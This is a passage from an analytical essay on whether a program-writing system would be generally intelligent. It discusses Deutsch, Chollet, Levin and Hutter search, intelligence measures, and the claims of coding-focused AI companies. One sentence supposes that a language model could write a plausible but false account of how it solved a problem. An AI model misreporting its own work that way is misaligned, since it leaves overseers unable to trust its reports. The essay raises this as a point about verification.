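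- A reads $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$.
- B copies $\phi(X)$.
- C makes A and B do their work in turn, and then puts the copy of the description into the new machine.

If we give the system the description $\phi(A+B+C)$, it builds another A, B and C and puts a copy of the description inside, so the new system can do the same. If we give it the description of a crane, it builds a crane. But the constructor can't lift what the crane can lift, and it doesn't need to understand cranes, because whoever wrote the description had already worked out how to assemble one.

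According to Hall, von Neumann's search for machines that could get past what he called the "complexity barrier" led him to self-reproduction. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann proposed a critical size above which machines could build others more complex and capable than themselves. Even above that size, being able to build a capable machine would be different from being able to do what that machine does.

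Yampolskiy says informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent". His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but then modifies its own code and solves it. If we count the modification as part of the solution, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this uses "can" very loosely. By the same reasoning, a newborn can already do calculus, because we could count twelve years of school as part of the solution.

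A better reply to von Neumann's example is that a program-writer can run the programs it writes. If it writes a chess program and uses it to choose its moves, the whole system plays chess. To do something similar, the constructor would have to build the crane onto itself. The program-writer needs no new parts, because it can run the program on the computer it already uses and save it for later.

So the answer depends on what we count as part of the system. The part that writes programs has only one skill, but if we include the computer and the stored programs, the system has every skill that those programs provide. Premise 3 already assumes this wider system, since it covers both writing programs *and running them*. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler similarly emphasizes producing new abilities, equating general intelligence with general capability development.

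The wider boundary should not include the customer. If a person has to notice each problem, choose the program to run and decide when it has stopped working, the person and machine together are generally intelligent, but the person already was without the machine. The reply is most convincing for a system that can be told the goal once, as one would tell a colleague, and then work out for itself which programs it needs.

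### Companies that start with code

Writing programs might also lead to general intelligence through the methods used to automate it. Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, counts a problem as AI-complete if the methods that produced a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem requiring intelligence. The first solver need not be able to do anything else. Tic-tac-toe fails this test because knowing how to build a perfect player gives us no idea how to build a machine that does original mathematics. Chow called the best Go programs of 2007 "hopelessly bad", but still guessed that Go would fail the test too.

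Some AI companies make a claim of this kind about code. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company's *A Path to Superintelligence* presents an autonomous coding system as both a practical product and a large step towards superintelligence. In a blog post that SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes, Reflection's staff wrote that the breakthroughs needed for such a system "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work". Reflection defines superintelligence as the ability to do most work that involves a computer, so the step from coding is smaller than it would be if the definition also included physical work, such as repairing cars.

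The AI company Poolside describes software engineering as "a proxy for general intelligence". It argues that developing software demands broad knowledge, planning and reasoning, and that every experiment involved can run on a computer. A computer can also check automatically whether a program compiles and passes its tests. Poolside uses this feedback for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI* reports that the company's models were attempting millions of tasks in 130,000 real code bases.

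Eiso Kant, one of Poolside's founders, told the World Economic Forum that he expected software development to be the first major economically valuable ability in which AI would match people. Hall had predicted the opposite in 2007, writing that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In *AGI*, Warner and Kant (2025) presented Poolside's approach and a demonstration of its coding agent to a conference of AI engineers.

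These companies have an interest in the claim because they sell coding systems or raise money to build them, and investors will pay more for a step towards general intelligence than for a programming aid. Their statements are good evidence of their strategy but weak evidence that it will work.

Poolside also treats the two abilities as different in its plan, which starts with software and later generalizes the models' capabilities "beyond software to all other fields". If writing software amounted to general intelligence, the company would not need the later step. That step may be difficult because some tasks in other fields lack the automatic feedback that makes code attractive for training. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but no such test exists for whether a nurse's rota is fair.

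## Deutsch's view that generality lies in creating explanations

Companies that train AI systems on code depend on tasks that a computer can check. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, holds that a mind is general because it can create explanations, and that nobody can specify or test this ability with such tasks. He agrees that a computer could have the ability, but he rejects premise 4 because he thinks a system could meet any number of specifications without it.

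### Universal computers and universal explainers

In the abridged version of his essay *Creative Blocks* posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch starts by arguing that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as we like, everything the laws of physics require physical objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do whatever a brain does, and an artificial general intelligence must be possible. Like Kaiser's version of premise 1, this argument covers brains as well as computers.

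*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, points out that Deutsch's 1980s proof seems to concern quantum computers, and so uses a broader notion of computation than Turing's. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though usually far more slowly.

On Deutsch's view, people differ from other computers in being universal explainers, able to explain whatever can be explained. Computational universality can't be the difference, because phones have it too. He thinks people are universal explainers because of the particular program their brains run. In 2012 he wrote that nobody was any better at programming a universal explainer than Turing would have been.

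Deutsch's account of how people create explanations comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to Popper, people form theories by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses, not by deriving them from observations. The resulting explanations often apply far beyond the cases that prompted them, which Deutsch calls their reach. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) contrasts the light bulb, which Edison developed by trial and error, with the first nuclear weapon, which nobody could plausibly have built without a theory of how it would work. Deutsch connects explanation with generality because someone who can explain how a thing works can deal with situations that nobody has met before.

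### The jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that systems people improve for a limited purpose can suddenly become universal, which he calls the jump to universality. For example, a script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet can spell any word in the language, including new ones. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could only calculate certain kinds of mathematical tables. His later Analytical Engine, which he never finished, could have run any program, given enough memory.

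Deutsch expects explanation to work the same way. He guesses that every true AI is a person, "a general-purpose explainer", and that the first one will come from a jump that starts with something much less powerful. In his view, a chatbot can gradually get better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking. The line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" appears in the summary of his talk *Knowledge creation and its risks* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence).

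Deutsch also thinks that a single idea might be all we lack. He argues that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But suppose that creating explanations takes four components and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth alone would account for the difference in ability, and a programmer would still have to build all four.

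### Why a list of answers cannot specify a new explanation

The 2012 essay argues that creating explanations differs from everything else we ask programs to do, because we cannot specify it in the same way. Deutsch compares two requests. One is for a program that converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer could give the formula

$$F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32,$$

or could simply list the right answers. For every tenth of a degree from −50 to 50, the list would have 1,001 lines. Any program that agrees with the list meets the specification, even one that just stores the list and looks up each answer.

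The other request is for a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that most astronomers believe in because the visible matter in galaxies is too little to account for how they move. Suppose Alice wants to order this program from Bob:

1. To specify it as she did the converter, Alice has to list the explanations that she would accept.
2. To list them, she has to think of them first.
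3. If Bob's program then prints one of them, it has not created a new explanation, because Alice already had it.
4. So Bob needs an algorithm that can create explanations, and Alice's list does nothing to help him write one.

Bob could cheat by solving the problem himself and hiding the solution in the program, but then the explanation of dark matter would be Bob's. Deutsch thinks people often do this without noticing. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says programmers can easily put in knowledge about which data are relevant, which already directs the program towards an answer. When the interviewer mentioned that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch replied that he thought the systems had matched chemical properties with properties of cells or bacteria, which he did not count as explanatory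 knowledge.

If he is right, the ability to write any program from a specification is not enough for general intelligence, because the people who write the specifications could be creating all the explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that an artificial general intelligence would have "no specifiable functionality". Programmers have improved chess programs by restricting them more and more narrowly to moves that lead towards winning. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game. Deutsch therefore thinks that adding predetermined abilities to a program will never make it general.

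### Recognising an answer and producing one

The dark-matter argument works against specifications that list outputs. But a specification can also state a test, and people can write a test without knowing what will pass it. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that $2^{67}-1$ is not a prime number, using a method that does not reveal any factors. For the next 27 years, mathematicians could say exactly what they were looking for, namely two whole numbers $p$ and $q$ greater than 1 such that

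$$p \times q = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927.$$

In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them had taken him years, but anyone can check them by multiplying.

A specification of this kind is a relation $R(x, y)$ that holds whenever $y$ is an acceptable answer to the problem $x$. Recognising an answer means checking whether $R$ holds for a given $x$ and $y$, while producing one means finding such a $y$ given only $x$. For problems in NP, such as the exam timetable, a computer can by definition recognise an answer quickly. Nobody has proved whether a computer can also always produce one quickly. This is the question of whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that it does not.

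The gap is narrower when a test gives some guidance. If we only learn that a guess has failed, we know almost nothing about where to look next. But suppose Cole could have asked whether his number had a factor between 2 and any limit he chose. The smaller factor can't be more than the square root of his number, which is about 12 billion. Each answer would have halved the range, so he would have needed at most 34 questions.

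A similar issue came up on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*. One participant objected that a program could generate random hypotheses about dark matter, work out what each one implies and keep those that fit the data. The participant said this might be very inefficient but would work, so the only remaining problem was speed. Another participant replied that this ignores how much computation it would take, and compared it to proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The objector answered that creativity is just search, guided by experience of similar problems. The reply was that this is correct but no more helpful than calling dark matter "just physics".

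The objector is right that Alice can ask for the explanation without already knowing it. But the reply matters more for the amended premise 2, because to stay within its budget, the program-writer has to tell promising guesses from hopeless ones long before any of them passes the test. Evolutionary algorithms, which make many variants of a program and keep the ones that score best, fail if every variant scores zero, because they can't tell which variants are promising.

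Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas that is far too large to search exhaustively. He denies only that the search has an objective fixed in advance, because objectives are ideas too and people revise them as they go. For example, in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and astronomers spent decades looking for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. A program written to find the planet would have had a clear test, but no result could have passed it.

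### Whether a computer could test an explanation

Alice's request would be an ordinary specification if a computer could test whether an explanation is good. A computer could do part of this testing. The same objector on LessWrong pointed out that a computer can compare a proposal about dark matter with existing measurements, whereas Turing's imitation game needs human judges.

Deutsch argues that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as fit the data. One of his examples is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. The myth fits the fact that winter comes every year, but it would fit just as well with a different god. In the modern explanation, the seasons follow geometrically from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and we can change little besides the angle.

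Elton noted in 2020 that nobody had yet formalised this idea, and looked for ways to measure it. He distinguishes how far we can change a theory without changing its predictions from how much we must change it to fit new data. For the former he suggests the size of the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models in some class that do almost as well as the best one. If $F$ is the class, $L(f)$ is the error of a model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the set is

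$$\{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

For example, suppose a class consists of 12 myths that differ only in which god is sad. All 12 fit equally well, so the Rashomon set is the whole class. Now suppose each theory in another class gives a different tilt for the Earth's axis, between 0 and 90 degrees. If measurements of the noon sun fix the tilt to within half a degree either way, only about one ninetieth of the class is left.

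The difficulty is choosing $F$. As Elton says, we can turn any explanation into any other by adding and removing enough parts, so we have to restrict $F$ before we can compare explanations. If $F$ also included theories in which spirits adjust the tilt of the Earth, astronomy would look as easy to vary as the myth. In machine learning, the designer can set $F$ by choosing a type of model and a number of parameters, but nobody knows what concepts a new explanation of dark matter will use, so nobody knows which rivals to include. Preferring simple theories does not solve this, because "Demeter did it" is very simple.

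Elton suggests using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, to measure the changes that new data require in a theory. No algorithm can compute it in every case, so a tester would have to estimate it.

Conscious Entities is more pessimistic. The post argues that people choose hypotheses by recognising good ones, and that recognition can't follow rules, because we would first have to recognise the things the rules apply to. But as one reader replied, each stage of recognition can rely on a more primitive one until the process reaches something hardwired. A computer's circuits distinguish a 1 from a 0 without consulting any further rule. So the argument does not show that an automatic test is impossible, although nobody in this debate has produced one.

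But the amended premise 2 also lets the person who asked judge the result, in place of an automatic test, and physicists can often recognise a good explanation that they could not have thought of. "Explain dark matter" is therefore a legitimate specification. It falls outside the amended premise only because of the budget, since skilled physicists have worked on it for decades without settling it.

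Programmers get smaller requests of the same kind all the time. An accountant who asks why the payroll program overpays one employee every leap year has no list of acceptable explanations, but can tell a good one from a bad one. A program-writer that could handle such requests would be creating explanations, though modest ones. Deutsch's argument is therefore convincing against a system that needs its customers to work everything out first, but much weaker against one that can start from an open question.

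### Whether people are universal explainers

Deutsch assumes that people can explain anything that can be explained. But nobody has unlimited memory, and a big enough difference in memory might amount to a difference in kind. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replies that all limits on our hardware come down to speed and memory, and that we can extend both. He says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. When Patel asks whether the matter within our reach might be finite, Deutsch answers that cosmological theories change about once a decade, and that a limit set by the universe would still not be a limit inherent in people.

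Extra memory lets us carry out longer computations, but it does not guarantee that we understand them. With enough paper and patience, a person could simulate someone else's brain by following instructions line by line and still have no idea what the other person had been thinking.

The analogy between computers and explainers is therefore limited. Turing proved that a universal machine is possible by describing one, but nobody has written down the program of a universal explainer, so nobody can prove that its explanations could cover everything. Deutsch argues that people who believe in limits to human understanding have to explain those limits. He does not claim that universality of computation is enough to rule them out. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch compares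 this to an appeal to the supernatural. He told Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory, so no experiment could refute it, but that any particular claim that a problem is insoluble is a bad explanation. This is a reason not to give up on a problem, but it is not much evidence that we can solve every problem, and if some explanation were beyond us, we might never find out.

Patel also questions whether the ability to explain is all or nothing. He gives the example of a cat that has never seen another cat open a door but may climb onto a counter and jump on the handle. The cat seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. Deutsch attributes this to a very sophisticated inherited program that lets animals cope with unfamiliar places. A wolf chasing a rabbit has to avoid trees in a pattern it has never seen, but he says another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances.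 He adds that animals can't tell stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining.

Patel brings up adults who cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that, except in cases such as brain damage, these adults differ from other people in what they have learned and wanted to learn. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study.

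These replies make the theory very hard to test, because few observations could count against it if clever animals are following inherited programs and struggling people lack the right culture or motivation. The theory is also rather easy to vary, which Deutsch himself considers a fault in an explanation. In the book he only "tentatively" assumes that there are no levels in between. If there are such levels, a program-writer might be good at explaining faults in software and hopeless at cosmology, and its generality would be a matter of degree.

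### What would convince Deutsch

Deutsch has discussed a possible test for general intelligence with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates their conversation to September 24, 2025. According to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, which cites Business Insider, Altman was collecting an award at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. His host, Mathias Döpfner, asked about Altman's favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

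Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. In Altman's example, the model could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*). Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

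This fits what Deutsch wrote in 2019. He expected that we would know an artificial general intelligence when we saw one, but denied that this would help anyone build one. Altman's test also relies on human judges and does not show programmers what to write.

A model's story of why it chose a problem matters as much to Deutsch as the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". A model that solved quantum gravity because OpenAI told it to would presumably not satisfy him. But the story is easier to fake than the physics, since a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it is true. Judges would have to compare the story with records of what the model did.

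If Deutsch requires a general intelligence to choose its own problems, even a program-writer that could explain anything on request would not qualify. That seems to be a requirement of autonomy rather than intelligence. A physicist who solves the problem of quantum gravity after her supervisor assigns it has created an explanation as surely as if she had chosen it herself. Deutsch could reply that she was free to refuse the problem and probably had to rethink it several times. Rethinking it may well be necessary for solving it, as it was with Mercury's orbit, but it is less clear why she also needs to be able to refuse it.

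## Exhaustive search and the view that efficiency is what counts

François Chollet and those who agree with him reject premise 4 without needing any theory of explanation. They can point to an exhaustive search program, only a few lines long, that given unlimited time meets every realizable specification with a reliable check. Hardly anyone would call that program intelligent. On this view, intelligence depends on how efficiently a system finds programs, not on how many it could eventually find.

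### A program-writer in four lines

The simplest search treats every string of bits as a program and tries the strings in order of length. A candidate that ran forever would block the search, so the candidates have to take turns:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each of the first n programs p
        run the check on p for at most n steps
        if p has passed, print p and stop
```

Suppose program number 500 works, its check takes 10,000 steps, and no other program passes sooner. The loop finds it in round 10,000, after about 330 billion steps. The same loop would write a sorting program or a payroll program, though it contains no knowledge of either task. The customer supplies the check. If no program can pass, the loop runs forever, and because of undecidability, no better loop could avoid this in every case.

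### Levin's universal search

The loop is wasteful because it gives program number 9,000 as much time as program number 1. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a better schedule. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed, and we will never wait more than twice as long as the faster one needs alone. To do this with infinitely many programs, we have to give most of them very small shares of the time. Levin's search gives a program of $l$ bits the share $2^{-l}$. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

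Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version for an ordinary computer:

1. Start with a time allowance of $t = 2$ steps.
2. Run each program of up to $\log_2 t$ bits for $t \cdot 2^{-l}$ steps, where $l$ is its length. When $t$ is 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
3. Check each output, and stop if one is correct.
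4. Otherwise double $t$ and go back to step 2.

To see how long this takes, suppose that some program of length $l$ solves the problem in $t^*$ steps, including the check. It succeeds as soon as its share is big enough, which happens when $t$ reaches $2^l \cdot t^*$. Since $t$ doubles each time, the final allowance $T$ is less than twice that. All the rounds together take at most $2 + 4 + \dots + T$ steps, which is less than $2T$. So

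$$\text{total time} < 4 \cdot 2^l \cdot t^*.$$

Chedid assumes that the program uses up its last allowance exactly, and so gets a bound half as large. Either way, the search takes about $2^l$ times as long as the program it finds.

Levin's method suits problems where we must find some $y$ with $g(y) = x$ and $g$ is easy to compute. Factoring is an example, because $g$ only has to multiply. The slowdown factor $2^l$ depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the number. So if an excellent 1,000-bit factoring program exists, Levin's search can already factor numbers of every size, at most about $10^{302}$ times more slowly than that program.

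We can also let $x$ be a specification and $y$ a program that meets it. The programs in the search are then methods for writing programs. If a brilliant program-writer is possible, Levin's search will eventually run it and check what it writes. The search is therefore also a program-writer, slower than the brilliant one by only a constant factor. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, but anyone who defines intelligence by efficiency has to count them.

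### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin's search is less useful when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, where, as far as Hutter knew, checking a product took about as long as computing it. The usual method takes about $2n^3$ steps. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows how fast the best one is.

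Hutter's algorithm, $M$, starts from a slow program or a formal specification, and looks for *proofs* that some other program does the same job faster. It runs three processes at once:

- A gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs in order. When it finds a proof that a program $p$ always gives the right output within a time limit $t_p$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
- B also gets 10%. It works out the time limits for the current input $x$ and picks the program with the lowest one.
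- C gets 80%. It runs the current favourite for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, Hutter shows that

$$\text{time}_M(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the limit $t_p(x)$, which is often very short. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input. For large enough inputs, $M$ takes little more than five times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. If a method exists that multiplies the tables in about $n^2 \log n$ steps, and someone could in principle prove this, $M$ already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables.

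The constants are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p) + l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O\big(l(\text{proof})^2\big),$$

where $l$ again means length in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, $40 \cdot 2^{1001}$ is already more than $10^{302}$ steps. We would have to pay this only once per problem, since process A could remember the proofs it had found, but nobody could pay it even once. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the work as a warning against notation that hides them. He adds that the theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems.

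### What coverage costs

Suppose a computer could test $10^{18}$ candidate programs a second, roughly the number of single arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform in that time.

| Length of program | Number of candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 weeks |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 8,000 bits (about a kilobyte) | about $10^{2408}$ | about $10^{2390}$ seconds |

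In ordinary text, 80 bits is ten characters, enough for `print(2+2)`. A kilobyte is about twenty lines of code. The universe is roughly $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Faster hardware hardly helps, because in the same time a computer a million times faster could search programs only 20 bits (two and a half characters) longer.

The same kind of argument can be made about memory instead of time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes a table that lists every possible conversation of up to $10^{20}$ bits, with a suitable reply to each. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass Turing's imitation game. The table is finite, so computability theory does not rule it out, but it would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks a computer cannot pass the test has to make a claim about resources.

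The same is true of anyone who thinks passing a test shows intelligence. If we ignore time and memory, the four-line loop can write every program we could check, so being able to write them all does not by itself show intelligence. But this does not refute the argument with the amended premise 2, because the loop could never keep to limits on time and memory like those of skilled people. A program-writer that did would have to find its programs without exhaustive search.

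One way to shrink the enormous factor is to use what the system has already learned. Chedid recalls Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to build new solutions out of references to old ones. Suppose a library holds 1,000 useful routines. Naming one takes about 10 bits, so a program that calls four in a row takes about 40 bits, even if the routines themselves fill several kilobytes. At $10^{18}$ candidates a second, the computer could try every such program in about a microsecond. Jürgen Schmidhuber built practical versions of Levin's search partly in this way, according to *Algorithmic Information Theory*. He also chose the programming language carefully and gave his systems problems of increasing difficulty. In one version that *The New AI* describes, each search uses probabilities adjusted after the earlier ones, so programs that resemble past successes get more time.

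### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knows before it starts on a task (priors), what it learns from practice (experience) and how far the task goes beyond that practice (generalization difficulty).

The formal version is about a system that writes programs. Suppose the task is to play a game:

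1. The system writes a program for playing it.
2. The game presents a situation, and the program responds.
3. A scoring function rates the response and gives feedback.
4. The system learns from the feedback and writes a new program.

When practice ends, the last program has to handle new situations without further help from the system, and its skill is its average score in them. Chollet regards the program as a product of intelligence that is not itself intelligent, and gives a program synthesis engine as an example of an intelligent system. So on his account, if anything in our argument is intelligent, it is the program-writer rather than the programs it writes.

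The measure is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C) \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching that level. The sum covers every course of practice $C$ that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability. $GD$, $P$ and $E$ stand for generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Each is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task, measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

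Suppose this program contains 1,000 bits of information. A system has 200 of them built in and gets 400 from practice, so $P = 0.2$ and $E = 0.4$. The other 400 are in neither the system nor the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice, so $GD = 0.4$. The fraction is $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. For a slower learner that has to see the same 400 bits twice, $E = 0.8$ and the fraction falls to 0.4.

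Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with three labelled points on a line. During practice, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both points labels a number "true" only if it is positive. This program fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A system that always returns the shortest program consistent with the data can therefore do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty, and those tasks add nothing to its score under Chollet's formula.

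Chollet's formula counts only information, not computing time, though he lists the efficient use of computation, time and energy as possible additions. This matters for exhaustive search, which is slow but can need very little information. The number $2^{67}-1$ determines its own factors, and a very short program can find them by trying every possible divisor. Cole needed almost no further information to factor it, yet it took him years. An exhaustive search with a good rule for choosing among the programs that fit could score well on Chollet's formula even if it took longer than the age of the universe. To explain what is wrong with the four-line loop, the formula's supporters therefore need to add a penalty for computation.

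It does raise a separate problem for the amended premise 2, whose budget does not cover training the program-writer. Chollet warns that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. A program-writer trained on most of the world's code might stay well within the budget and still score low on his measure. Defenders of premise 4 can answer that people also owe most of their skill to long training, and that we don't think less of a surgeon for it. Chollet would agree that the surgeon is skilled, but would judge her intelligence by how quickly she learned an unfamiliar operation.

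Chollet presents this definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to show that the ability to write many programs is poor evidence of intelligence until we know how the system acquired that ability.

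### Two other measures

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

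Their measure adds up the agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Simpler environments count more, and one that takes 10 more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much.

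*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simple ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this exactly. The most intelligent agent on this measure is therefore an idealized exhaustive search, which the efficiency view regards as unintelligent.

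Legg and Hutter care about speed. They remark that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. But their formula measures speed by the number of exchanges with the environment. An agent that learned the bias of the coins after five tosses would get full credit for that, even if it had computed for a century between tosses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restating the definition with Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which favours environments that are quick to simulate, but this would still not penalise the agent for the time it spends computing.

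Venkatasubramanian and colleagues wanted a measure that researchers could calculate. Their g-index, built for their language of ready-made blocks, follows Chollet's scheme but compares programs instead of using Kolmogorov complexity. A score $\Omega$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the right program for a new task differs from the nearest program in the training set. The generalization difficulty is $e^{10\Omega}$, so it rises from 1 for a familiar task ($\Omega = 0$) to about 150 at $\Omega = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\Omega = 1$.

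They count computation as experience:

$$E = \log_2(\text{computing power} \times \text{training time}),$$

with power in trillions of operations per second and time in seconds. A day of training at 100 trillion operations per second gives an $E$ of about 23, and each doubling adds 1. The g-index thus penalizes a system for extra training, though only mildly. It has no penalty for a search that begins after training, when the task arrives. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues deal with such systems separately, by placing a chess program that tries every possible move at Level 0 of their scale, "no generalization".

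| Measure | What raises the score | Does computing time lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in many environments | No |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Skill at unfamiliar tasks after little practice | No, but Chollet suggests it as an option |
| Venkatasubramanian and colleagues | Correct programs for unfamiliar tasks after little training | Yes, during training |

### If finding were as easy as checking

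None of these measures fully captures the complaint about exhaustive search, which is that it takes too long. We can test that complaint by imagining a search that has the same coverage but is fast. This would be possible if P equalled NP and somebody found a practical algorithm. A polynomial-time algorithm might not be practical. As Aaronson notes, one that took $n^{10{,}000}$ steps would count as efficient in theory. And if P equals NP, Levin's search, known since 1973, already solves the solvable cases of every NP problem in polynomial time, but its constant factor is too large for practical use.

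Suppose we have a good algorithm for NP problems. It could quickly tell us whether any program of at most 8,000 bits passes these 50 tests within a million steps each. This question is in NP because anyone who had such a program could confirm it with at most 50 million steps of testing. We could also use the algorithm to find the program, by asking whether some solution starts with 0, fixing that bit, and then asking about the next. This would take about 8,000 questions, much as Cole could have found his factor with 34. We could even require the program to be right on *every* input up to a given length, because if P equals NP, a computer can also quickly decide whether any of those inputs is a counterexample.

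So a short routine would, in a reasonable time, write small programs to meet any bounded specification that a computer could check. Would the routine be intelligent?

There are good reasons to answer yes. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson quotes, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could quickly find any proof of up to $n$ symbols. He wrote that it could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Aaronson thinks there is an excellent chance that such a machine could solve the other Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. It would also help scientists find hypotheses that fit their data. This can be so hard that a fast general method for doing it would break widely used cryptographic codes, and our routine would be such a method.

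The routine would pass another test that philosophers have proposed. John Searle argued that a program could hold a conversation without understanding anything. Many critics replied that this seems plausible only if we picture something like the giant table of conversations. They said we would have to suppose that a *compact and efficient* program had concepts and could reason in order to explain how it conversed so well. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency makes the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

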